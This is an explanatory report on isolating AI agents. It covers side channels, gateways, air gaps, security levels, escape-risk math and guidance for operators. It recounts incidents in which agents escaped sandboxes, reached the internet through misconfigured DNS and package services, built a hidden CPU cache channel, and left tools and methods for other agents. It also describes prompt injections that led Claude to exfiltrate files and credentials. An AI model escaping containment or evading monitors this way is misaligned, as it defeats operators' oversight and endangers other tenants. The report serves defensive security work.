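Separate hardware also stops a kind of leak that doesn't require escaping the sandbox. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. Virtual machines on the same processor often share some of these caches. They can't read each other's data directly, but each one's activity affects what stays in the cache, and therefore how long the others' memory requests take. A program that measures these delays can infer something about another virtual machine. The leak is one of Lampson's covert channels if software in the other machine is designed to send the information,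 and a side channel if the leak is unintentional.

Processors also predict what a program will do next and start the work early, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work may have used data the program isn't allowed to read, and can leave traces of that data in the cache. The Spectre attacks, public since 2018, recover the data from these traces.

The survey *Memory Under Siege* (2025) describes early work in which researchers got their own virtual machine placed beside a chosen target in a public cloud, and later work that extracted encryption keys from neighbouring virtual machines. Many people still assumed Spectre-type attacks would fail in a real cloud, where other programs create noise and the attacker knows little about the machine.

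In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues (2026) combined two processor weaknesses that defenders considered harmless on their own and read the memory of other virtual machines on a commercial cloud. Under noisy conditions, they took 15 hours on average to obtain a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine. According to the project page of their group, VUSec, the cloud was Google's, and the attack could also reveal which customers shared the same physical machine and what programs they ran.

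According to CyberScoop, the researchers rented dedicated hosts for these experiments to avoid harming real customers. On AWS, they could leak only non-sensitive data belonging to the host. Google paid them more than $150,000, the highest reward its cloud programme had given, and both companies have patched their systems against the attack. Amazon sponsored part of the research.

Patches have not ended the problem, because researchers keep finding gaps in earlier defences. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes a 2025 attack from ETH Zurich that leaks memory across the guest-host boundary on every AMD Zen processor and on older Intel ones. VUSec's *Training Solo*, from the same year, reports two hardware flaws that reopened leaks between guests, and from host to guest, on Intel processors. Software caches can leak too. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that timing access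 to the Linux page cache revealed several actions by a website's users and administrators across isolation boundaries.

These leaks are usually slow, so small secrets are at much greater risk than large files. Cloudflare Workers, for example, runs many customers' programs side by side without virtual machines. The fastest recent attack on it leaked up to 12 bits per second, The Hacker News reported in August 2026. At that speed, an attacker who knew where to look would need about 21 seconds to steal a 256-bit key and about 21 years to steal a gigabyte.

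Agents can use shared hardware too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that, in a test OpenAI described in October 2026, agents in separate microVMs were asked to communicate and did so through the hardware they shared.

Giving each tenant a separate processor may not prevent leaks between tenants if they share other parts of the server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between graphics processors in one host. An operator worried about such leaks should give each tenant a separate machine.

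### A separate network and its gateways

An agent that has taken over a machine on a separate network still can't connect directly to the company's other systems or to the internet. Equipment outside the machine enforces this restriction, so root access to the machine doesn't let the agent change it. The agent can still attack anything the network's gateways allow it to contact.

OpenAI's experience since July shows that gateways are hard to keep safe. After agents reached the internet through a shared package service, the company cut most connections from its research systems but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

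On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agent found a misconfigured DNS service (DNS translates names into internet addresses) and used it to query a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training for 11 days and added blocks in two independent layers.

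During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack copies of its research systems. Business Standard quotes the company as saying the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression library, that affects Envoy, a program many companies use to forward network traffic. A gateway also runs software, and software that does more is likely to have more flaws.

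OpenAI fixed or restricted what the agents found and resumed training on 1 October. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a company statement saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The statement doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that a monitor would notice. The tests were demanding, though. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents had source code and configuration details, and that some tests started with an agent already in full control of its host. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators haven't verified all the fixes.

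OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, according to Diario TI. The new arrangement is therefore not an air gap, although headlines described it as training "without internet access".

### An agent on isolated hardware

Suppose the developer's company puts the agent's command line on an isolated machine. The model usually runs elsewhere, on an AI company's servers with many graphics processors. Commands therefore have to cross a link to the isolated machine, and their output has to cross back, perhaps hundreds of times while the agent repairs one test.

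The company can restrict the link by putting a relay between the two sides. The relay is a small computer that sends the isolated machine one command at a time and accepts one plain-text reply to each, of at most 20 kilobytes. The isolated machine can't choose where a reply goes or open a connection of its own. If the relay allows 500 commands per session, at most 10 megabytes can leave in each session, so copying out a 50-gigabyte customer database would take at least 5,000 sessions.

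But a password fits easily into one reply, so the company still has to keep passwords off the isolated machine. A reply can also contain instructions that an attacker planted, for example in a comment in the test's source code. If the same model can send email or use the company's other systems, those instructions could lead it to do harm there without any program leaving the isolated machine.

A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other, so no data can travel back. It can't replace the relay, because the model has to receive replies, but it suits traffic that only has to move one way.

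- A diode pointing inwards can deliver software packages. Had OpenAI's package service received its packages this way and had no other outside link, agents could have taken it over and left messages in it, but they couldn't have used it to reach the internet. A malicious package could still come in.
- A diode pointing outwards can deliver logs to a machine where the agent can't alter them. Nobody can send commands back through it, though an agent could hide secrets in the logs.

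The receiver can't report missing data through a diode, so the sender has to transmit extra copies or error-correcting information. The receiver also can't request packages on demand, so it can install only those that somebody has already sent.

Wiping the machine between runs prevents one agent from leaving tools or keys for the next, which OpenAI's agents did in July. The operator erases the disks and reinstalls everything from a trusted copy. Any service the agents share also needs to be wiped and reinstalled this way.

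Erasing a server's disks doesn't erase its firmware, the software stored in chips on the main board and other components. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller, and returned it. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, the change was still there. A management controller is a small second computer that lets staff restart and reinstall a server remotely, often over its own network. If an operator isolates a server but leaves this controller on the ordinary company network, the controller provides a way around the isolation.

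### What crosses an air gap

The US government's glossary of security terms defines an air gap as a separation with no physical connection, where people move any data by hand. Neither an automatic data diode nor the relay meets this definition. Nobody could carry 500 commands and replies across by hand for every failing test, so the model has to run inside the air gap too. The operator needs graphics processors and a copy of the model there. Most organisations would have to use an open-weight model, because the companies with the strongest models don't share their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

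If the model runs inside the physically separated system, people carry in only the project and its packages, and carry out only the finished repair. An agent that escapes its sandbox then can't attack an outside company, send stolen data over the internet or download a newly published exploit.

People can still carry malicious files across an air gap. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that could spread on USB sticks, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control systems had no internet connection. Symantec, a security company, traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected outside companies and relied on their staff or equipment to carry the worm into the plant. The attackers couldn't count on controlling the worm once it was inside, so they put its instructions in the code beforehand. An AI agent inside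 an air gap can make new plans as it runs, but it still needs a way to get anything out.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that import files into sensitive systems to convert them first to a simpler format, send them through a one-way device, and check them again on the other side. Conversion destroys much of what an attacker might hide in a complicated document. It works less well for an agent's output, because source code is already plain text and can do harm when somebody runs it. A person or a separate system has to review the code before anyone uses it.

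Machines can also signal to each other without a network. In September, Noam Brown of OpenAI mentioned research in which two air-gapped computers, side by side, communicated through their temperature sensors. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2015, researchers in Israel sent about eight bits an hour. A 256-bit key would take 32 hours at that rate. For most operators, this is a much smaller concern than USB sticks. An attacker needs control of both machines, and moving them apart stops the signalling.

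Supply chains and staff are harder to deal with, because hardware can arrive with altered firmware and an employee can memorize data and leave with it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes this second risk for methods of building better models, which a person may be able to explain in a short conversation or let someone see on a screen.

### What the highest threats require

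Dinaburg, whose virtual machine an AI model escaped three times, advises treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for attackers such as state hacking units. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, provides the best-known scale for defending AI systems against such attackers. It examines 38 ways to attack an AI company and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand.

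| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

According to the report, nobody in 2024 could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. SecurityWeek reports that some of the necessary measures, including completely isolated networks, could take about five years to put in place.

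Later work on the fifth level sets more detailed requirements, including an air-gapped network and enclaves for the weights where only approved software may run. Where sites have to exchange data, the link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, following a US National Security Agency rule, so that one flawed product doesn't expose the traffic. The plans aim to make the fifth level possible by 2028 or 2029, so companies would have to start designing buildings and ordering hardware now. In an essay for IFP, a US policy institute, members of the RAND team proposed a national effort to reach this level.

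RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights, not agent sandboxes. The later work, for example, calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the link carries one megabit per second, copying them out takes about 93 days, which gives defenders a good chance to notice. The same link carries a 100-byte password or attack command in less than a thousandth of a second. Limiting bandwidth is therefore a strong defence against weight theft but a weak one against an agent that only needs to send a short message.

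The levels are still useful to an operator who runs agents on the same network as valuable weights, because those agents start inside the defences.

### What isolation costs

Isolation takes away tools agents normally rely on. OpenAI replaced the live web with an "offline world" of stored pages so that its agents could still learn to browse and use applications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Few organisations could build a substitute on that scale. An agent repairing a test needs much less, perhaps a local store of packages and documentation, but it will fail whenever the store lacks something it needs. An impossible task may also give the agent a reason to attack the boundary, as the July incident suggests.

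Separation also slows development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's stricter safety requirements, of which isolation is only one part, delay its model releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would add heavy overhead, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. Separation makes training across several sites especially difficult, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. One speculative proposal for the fifth level would have people carry those updates between sites once a day.

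Updates also take longer to reach isolated machines. Under the exposure model in the section on kernel exploits, a host that takes weeks instead of days to patch is exposed to known flaws for much more of the year. Outside attackers can't easily reach an isolated host during that time, but the agent is already running code on it. Isolation may therefore make the sandbox easier to escape while making the surrounding network much harder to leave. That tradeoff is good if the isolated network contains nothing valuable, but poor if it holds model weights or other customers' data.

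## How to match the sandbox to the agent

Stronger isolation is more expensive, runs slower and leaves the agent with fewer tools, so an operator has to decide whether the sandbox only needs to contain accidents or must also resist an adversary. The choice depends heavily on how good the model is at writing exploits. If it can't exploit a kernel, a well-configured container may be enough. Switching off the developer's safeguards is like choosing a more skilled model, because the model can then write exploits that the safeguards would have blocked.

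Long runs give an agent more time to get stuck and look for a way around the sandbox, and parallel runs raise the chance that at least one agent will do so. Untrusted input, such as email or a stranger's code, gives an outsider a way to make the agent attack. The operator also has to consider how much damage an escape would do, which depends on whether other tenants share the host and on the value of what is outside the sandbox.

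### How the number of runs changes the risk

If an agent attempts an escape in a share p of its runs, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, then a run ends in an escape with probability pq. By the earlier formula for retries, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. In the earlier formula a × e × s, p is a and q is e × s.

The table sets p at 1 in 10,000. The inputs are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

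| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 0.4% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The middle row roughly matches the earlier example of Mythos Preview on a promptly patched container host. The bottom row is an optimistic guess for a well-maintained microVM. One developer might never reach 1,000 runs on a project, while a large service could quickly pass 10 million, so a container that is a reasonable choice for the developer can be a bad one for the service.

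Newer models raise q even if the operator changes nothing. Their exploits work more often, and a model that can find its own zero-days, as the one in Dinaburg's test did, doesn't need a published flaw.

Halving p helps as much as halving q, but a low p is harder to rely on because p depends on the model's behaviour, which varies with the task and the instructions. An attacker who can plant text in the agent's input can also raise p.

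### When agents share discoveries

The formula assumes that agents learn nothing from one another's attempts. Suppose an escape requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any given one. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of making all three, so 1,000 separate agents have about a 0.1% chance of producing an escape. If the 1,000 agents can read one another's notes, each discovery only has to be made once. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^1000 for each discovery, and the chance of getting all three is about 99.99%.

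These numbers are also invented, but GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents shared a working method in much this way in July. Once one agent has a method, q rises sharply for every agent that can read about it. An operator who runs many agents should estimate the risk for the whole group and remove the places where agents can leave messages for one another.

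Repeated attempts don't always help an attacker as much as the formula predicts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, compared with about 5 to 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If each of the 100 attempts had independently had a 0.1% chance, the attacker would have succeeded nearly 10% of the time. Even so, the risk after 100 attempts was about 50 to 60 times the risk after one.

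### Why two layers can fail together

A second layer of defence adds less protection when one flaw can defeat both layers. The chance that a microVM and a firewall both fail is the chance that the microVM fails multiplied by the chance that the firewall fails once the microVM has. If each fails to stop an attacker 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a single flaw that defeats both also turns up 1 time in 500, both fail about 1 time in 480, roughly 21 times as often. PwnEscape was a flaw of this kind, because Vercel's microVMs and its host firewall both relied on the host's kernel.

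Counting a sandbox's layers can therefore give a misleading idea of its strength. Anthropic runs code for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and lists six main isolation mechanisms. The guest kernel enforces four of them, so an agent that takes over that kernel can defeat all four at once. The other two operate from outside the guest and would still work. Anthropic knows this and deliberately keeps the four inner mechanisms simple.

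Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026) recommends designing each layer as if an attacker had already broken the one above it. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* similarly treats the agent as capable and persistent, and requires controls that work independently. Both companies sell security products and so have a commercial interest in recommending more layers, but the rule is useful. Operators can test each layer by asking whether it would still work if an attacker had full control of the others. OpenAI's outbound network rule passed this test on 9 July, when it blocked an agent that had root on the virtual machine.

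Layers can also share weaknesses outside the kernel. If one administrator's password opens both the host and the firewall, an attacker who steals it defeats both. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, as in the Mythos 5 incident.

Adding a layer to a sandbox may give the agent another way out. Anthropic reports that gVisor, the system-call filter and the hypervisor have been dependable across its products, while a proxy it wrote failed. A proxy passes on network requests for other programs, so it usually has access that the agent lacks. GitLab warns that lists of permitted destinations carry the same risk, because an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains that service's connections. It recommends blocking the functions that ordinary clients never use and limiting what the service can contact.

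### What published guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after the summer's incidents, and plans to replace it with formal guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes two four-level scales. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model hosted locally. The compute isolation scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other workloads, without any isolation, to an agent on dedicated hardware. A virtual machine on a shared server therefore can't reach the top level, however good its hypervisor is.

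The NCSC says organisations should always run agents in a sandbox and use several layers of isolation, because an agent may find a flaw in one of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also wants the agent's code, the supporting services and the servers that run the model kept apart where possible. The organisation must decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it can accept. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the operator to work out which level of isolation suits which agent.

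The US agencies CISA and the NSA co-wrote broader guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NCSC and partner agencies in Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations to plan for what could go wrong and to consider whether something simpler than an agent could do a repetitive task. It also recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general still. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, says the framework is a guide to governing risk across an organisation and doesn't grade individual sandboxes.

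*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 by the blogger georgebuilds, scores a product's strength from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | No cap on memory |
| 1 | The agent's process can ignore the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
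| 2 | Software enforces it, and only the operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic must pass through |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and the process can't undo it | Namespaces and system-call filters |
| 4 | The protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all | No network card, or login keys kept outside |

The separate scores are useful because a product can be strong at one layer and weak at another. E2B, which uses Firecracker, gets a 4 for compute isolation but only a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets the operator puts in its environment. Claude Code on a developer's own machine gets a 3 for compute isolation and a 1 for credentials. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so neither product meets that standard alone. georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the best score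 at each layer.

The scale works better for accidents than for adversaries. A score of 3 means the process can't undo the limit, but a kernel exploit can. MicroVMs get a 4, which implies that there is no route to the host, although PwnEscape used one. Coder's chief executive estimates that OpenAI's network boundary would have scored a 2, which is enough for the taxonomy's data-theft rule, but agents got through it. Taking the best score at each layer also misses flaws that several products share. Most scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on testing. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how quickly an operator would notice an escape and respond.

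### Does configuration matter more than the type of isolation?

georgebuilds calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials "a false sense of security". Coder's chief executive goes further and argues that the real problem in July was a badly built sandbox, so the escape itself is a distraction.

Good evidence supports the general claim. The accidental break-ins during cyber evaluations went through open connections, and Replit's agent deleted a database using access it already had. Anthropic describes a theft in which Claude Cowork's virtual machine worked as intended. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the permitted list. Anthropic fixed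 this by checking whose key a request carries as well as where it is going.

Anthropic's stronger boundaries held, which is partly why the failures appeared elsewhere, so its record doesn't show that the type of isolation is unimportant. A company that replaced gVisor with ordinary containers because nobody had broken gVisor would remove the protection that produced the good record. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so nobody has measured how much each part contributes.

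Sandboxes are also hard to configure well. Rashidi's survey covers ShellSieve, a tool that looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. It could get around 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass. Listing what an agent may do is usually safer than listing what it may not do, but a list of permitted sites can still include one where the agent can upload stolen files.

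The July incident only partly supports the argument. Tighter limits on the package service's own connections could have kept the agents off the internet, but no setting would have removed the zero-days they used. Network and credential rules also depend on isolation, because an agent that takes over the machine enforcing those rules can change them.

To guard against accidents, operators should work on configuration first. If a skilled attacker might be inside the sandbox, configuration and isolation both need to be strong, because the attacker will exploit whichever is weaker.

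### A developer's own coding agent

For the agent repairing a failing test, a process sandbox or a container is a reasonable minimum. It should expose only the project folder, allow network access to only a few sites, and contain no long-lived logins. Anthropic's deployment guide likewise says its lightweight sandbox is a significant improvement for many individual developers without complicating setup much. The company reports that adding this sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, which should make the remaining prompts easier to take seriously. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a similar four-layer setup: a clean environment, a file sandbox, limits on tools, and forced confirmation for some actions.

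These limits can work even when the user passes on the attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a harmless-looking prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the address would have stopped all 24.

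Developers whose tools work in a microVM should use one, because it is little burden, the packages the agent installs are untrusted code, and the next model upgrade may bring better exploits. A microVM is especially worthwhile when the agent works unattended or on a stranger's repository. A lighter sandbox is for developers who would otherwise use none.

### A company agent that reads outside email

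Anyone who knows the address can send this agent instructions and try 100 versions for almost nothing, so the company can't treat p as small. If the agent doesn't need to run code, the company should remove its command line, which takes away most routes to a kernel exploit. If it does need to, the company should run the code in gVisor or a microVM with no direct internet access.

The company should also limit what the agent can do with what it reads. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the login keys and allow only the actions the job requires, such as reading one mailbox and saving drafts. A person should approve any message to a new recipient. One agent could also read the mail and pass only structured facts, such as an order number and a date, to a second agent that can act. Anthropic warns that this gives attackers a new way in if the second agent trusts those facts more than it would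 the original email.

A company that can't both restrict the agent's actions and run it in a microVM should choose the restrictions, because a microVM won't stop an attacker who simply asks the agent to email the customer list. The microVM is still worth having because an attachment can carry an exploit. But an agent that needs approval for every reply saves little time, and people who approve hundreds of messages stop reading them. For routine mail, a form or a fixed script may be better than an agent, as the joint government guidance suggests.

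### A service that runs many customers' agents

Here n is very large, and some customers may be attackers, since anyone with a payment card can usually open an account. Each session needs its own microVM or gVisor sandbox, and two customers should never share a guest. With Firecracker, the provider should use the jailer and turn off nested virtualization. The provider should also enforce the main network rules on a separate machine. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that its chat service, claude.ai, runs on Anthropic's servers, where it must protect its own systems and keep customers apart.

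Few customers would pay for a server of their own, although after PwnEscape a customer could reasonably argue that no shared host is safe and that every tenant should have its own hardware. The table supports part of this argument, since even at q = 0.001, ten million sessions give a 63% chance of at least one escape. A better compromise is to offer dedicated hosts to customers with valuable data and limit what an escape can expose elsewhere by putting fewer customers on each shared host. An escape threatens 99 other customers on a host shared by 100, but only 9 on a host shared by 10.

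The provider should also plan for detection. Anthropic found that its customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, because the boundary that contains the agent also keeps monitoring tools out. A provider therefore needs logs from both the guest and the host, and should store them where the agent can't change them.

### A frontier model tested for cyber ability

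A test with safeguards off combines nearly every risk factor. The model is skilled, it has been told to attack something, and many copies may run for days on tasks they can't solve. The operator should plan as if p were 1. Even if q were only 0.001, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs would then be 63%.

These tests belong on dedicated hardware and a separate network with no internet connection. Each agent should run in a microVM with tools and packages already downloaded, and the operator should wipe the machines and any shared services between runs. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC also recommends a disconnected environment that contains the necessary tools and information. If the test system must stay connected to an internal service, GitLab recommends treating that service as if it were exposed to the internet.

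Evaluators have good reason to worry that a test without internet access could underestimate a model, since human attackers use the internet. A developer might then release a dangerous model. AISI allowed internet access in its July tests for this reason and says that such settings have been common practice. A local copy of documentation and published exploits can replace much of what an agent would look up. For tasks that need a live connection, the evaluator can run a separate, smaller test that permits only a few sites and has a person watching who can block the agent's actions. Offline results should carry a warning that they may be too low.

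This case needs more than monitoring. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the August disclosures that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". The NCSC says operators must be able to stop agents immediately, which may mean cutting both their network access and their connection to the model. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can notice a problem and stop the run.
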